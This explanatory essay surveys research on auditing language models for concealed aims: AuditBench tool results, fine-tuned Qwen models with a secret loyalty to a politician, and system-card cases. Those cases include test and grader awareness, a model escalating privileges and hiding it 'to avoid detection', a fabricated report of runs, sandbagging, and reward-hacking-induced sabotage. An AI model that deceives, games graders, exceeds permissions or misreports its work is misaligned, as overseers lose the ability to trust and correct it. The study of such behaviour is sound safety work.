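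AuditBench does not establish that internals contain little information, because an agent can fail to use relevant evidence that a tool finds. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". On a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering caused a different problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

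The gap also affects black-box tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Much of the best tools' advantage came from having another model do this work. White-box tools might improve similarly if they had better filtering and an investigator that could follow up on their results. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that how a tool is packaged for the agent may matter less as agents become more capable.

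Internal readings helped auditors find one behaviour but not another. On one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 audits. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 and activation oracles to 14, though two of the black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, which may never have activated this behaviour. Having the model write the user's turn succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with milder training, because the invented users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, which acted like a backdoor's trigger.

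AuditBench also didn't test tools that compare each model's internals with those of the original Llama.

### A secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger studied secret loyalty, which is even harder to find by chatting with a model. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to be loyal to a certain politician. When a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encourage the user to act. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

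The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the condition, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The auditors tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, with increasing amounts of information:

- They knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, or that it might have a secret loyalty. No technique detected anything.
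- They also knew which kind of user activates the loyalty, but not the principal. Again, no technique detected anything.
- They knew the principal but not the kind of user. Success rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the technique.

Each success rate comes from only 30 responses, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. But at the levels where the auditors didn't know the principal, none of the main models' 1,800 responses revealed the loyalty, and Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals.

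The audit was still difficult when Petri was given both the principal and the condition. The three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations, but the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking responses in 70%. An auditor without this comparison could easily have accused a harmless model.

Comparing average outputs wouldn't have helped detect the loyalty. On ordinary chats, the KL divergence between each loyal model and its original was below 0.006 nats, partly because the training penalised divergence there. Lamerton and Roger also trained versions with far more ordinary conversation mixed into the data. These diverged about six times as much from the original but showed the loyalty slightly less often, so average divergence is a poor indicator of whether a model is loyal to anyone.

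Lamerton and Roger didn't try internal methods. They suggest that such methods may work better, citing the probes that detected sleeper agents. But those probes needed a prompt that activated the backdoor, and finding the right prompt was the main difficulty in this audit. Comparing the models' weights or activations with those of the original Qwen model seems more promising for an auditor who doesn't know the principal, but nobody has reported doing this with these models.

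Another language model did find signs of the loyalty by reading samples of the training data. In a dataset where one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven samples it rated most concerning were harmful. When one conversation in 32 was harmful, one of the three samples it rated most concerning was harmful. This may be enough to start an investigation, but only the developer is likely to have the training data.

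### Models in which nobody planted a secret

When a developer examines its own new model, no red team knows the right answer. The clearest published cases come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it releases with its models. Besides probes and sparse autoencoders, Anthropic uses an activation verbaliser, which describes the activation at one token in words. It resembles an activation oracle, and its descriptions can likewise be fluent and plausible but wrong.

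#### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was an early example. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when it read staged emails that tempted it to commit blackmail. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception.

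Sonnet 4.5 often said that it was being tested, so someone reading only its text could have had the same worry. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports a search for cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic ran automated audits and removed scenarios that referred to testing. In 7.6% of the model's turns, either the text or the verbaliser's descriptions showed awareness of a test, and in most of these turns only the descriptions did. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

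In one scenario, a credit union's customer asked questions that hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model suggested crisis services and, in its written reasoning, treated the customer as a real person. But the verbaliser's descriptions included the phrase "AI safety test scenario".

Anthropic checked these readings in three ways:

- **Real use.** In about 2,700 turns from its employees' coding sessions, the verbaliser indicated awareness of a test in only seven, or roughly 0.3%. But ordinary coding differs from a conversation with a suicidal bank customer in many ways. The verbaliser might associate dramatic situations with tests whether or not the model does, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in high-stakes use.
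- **A second method.** A probe trained on prompts with and without a mention of testing agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic's published examples, including the credit union, are cases that both methods flagged.
- **Intervention.** In an early version of the model, suppressing three vectors related to testing and monitoring modestly increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Suppressing random vectors had smaller effects or none.

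The intervention is the best evidence that these representations affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that the verbaliser was right about any particular conversation. Suppressing a vector related to monitoring might also weaken the model's general caution.

For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic compared probes and the verbaliser with a black-box method, which was to ask the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The three measures agreed only weakly. On audits based on real coding sessions, the probe scores were similar to those from actual sessions, but the verbaliser and the model's own answers both indicated much more awareness of being tested. So in this case, asking the model gave the same warning as the verbaliser, and the probes missed it. However, Anthropic notes that the question may have led the model to a conclusion it hadn't reached before.

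All the measures rose when the scenarios were more suspicious, which suggests that they detect something real. It also means a test of very unusual behaviour may never look realistic. A model might become suspicious in the same situation in real life, and then its behaviour in the test would still be a good guide to how it would behave in real use. Anthropic can't check this because it has no comparable set of real high-stakes conversations.

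#### Thinking about the grader

During training, a grader, which can be a system or another model, scores the responses. In one case from the Mythos Preview card, a task forbade macros, but the model used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. Its text didn't mention a grader, but the verbaliser's reading of its internal state described a signal to "potential checkers". The variable looks suspicious by itself, so the reading mainly helps distinguish a trick from a mistake. Anthropic didn't test whether thinking about a grader caused the action.

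Anthropic did run such a test on Mythos 5. Suppressing representations of the grader made the model less likely to advertise its good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. It also lowered the model's training score. The suppression mostly affected presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. Over the course of training, the verbaliser indicated awareness of the grader far more often than a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning did.

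Sparse autoencoders failed to find this awareness in either model. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoders hadn't learned a suitable feature or that its own method of interpreting features was inadequate. An auditor who had used only sparse autoencoders would have reported that neither model had this awareness.

#### Actions with an innocent explanation

Internal readings can also cast doubt on the reason a model gives for its actions. An early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it wrote code that would run with higher privileges and then disable itself. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. At the same point, the verbaliser's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection", and features related to strategic manipulation and concealment were active. However, the model had already called its approach "sneaky"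 in its text, so a careful reader would have been suspicious without any internal tool.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model that wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its runs. The model could not execute code, so there had been no runs. The transcript alone shows that the claim is false. The verbaliser's output also described the model as "inventing a narrative", which makes the claim look more like a lie than confusion.

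An AI investigator found this case by searching transcripts for differences between the text and the internal readings. A behavioural monitor had already flagged these transcripts as concerning, and most came from an early version of the model. People then reviewed the results. This is a good way to find examples, but it can't show how common they are or how often the readings are wrong. Anthropic doesn't consider any of the patterns a sign of serious misalignment, but it is judging its own models with its own tools, and outsiders can't check the readings from the published cases.

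In the same system card, Anthropic relied on text alone to check whether Mythos 5.1 was sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities. It had a model grade 800 transcripts, and the model found no sign of deliberate failure. Cedar would probably have passed such a check. A model that started sandbagging without being trained to might be easier to catch, because it would be more likely to write out its reasoning about sandbagging.

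#### When there may be nothing to read

These methods can find a concealed aim only if the model represents it. The models in AuditBench probably represent theirs, because many readily confessed before the researchers trained them not to. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by contrast, describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also attempted sabotage, which nobody had trained them to do. Some models that become misaligned this way may have no internal representation of their misalignment, only a tendency to act badly in certain situations. An auditor could read every activation from an ordinary conversation with such a model and find no concealed aim, so the audit would have to include situations in which the model might misbehave.
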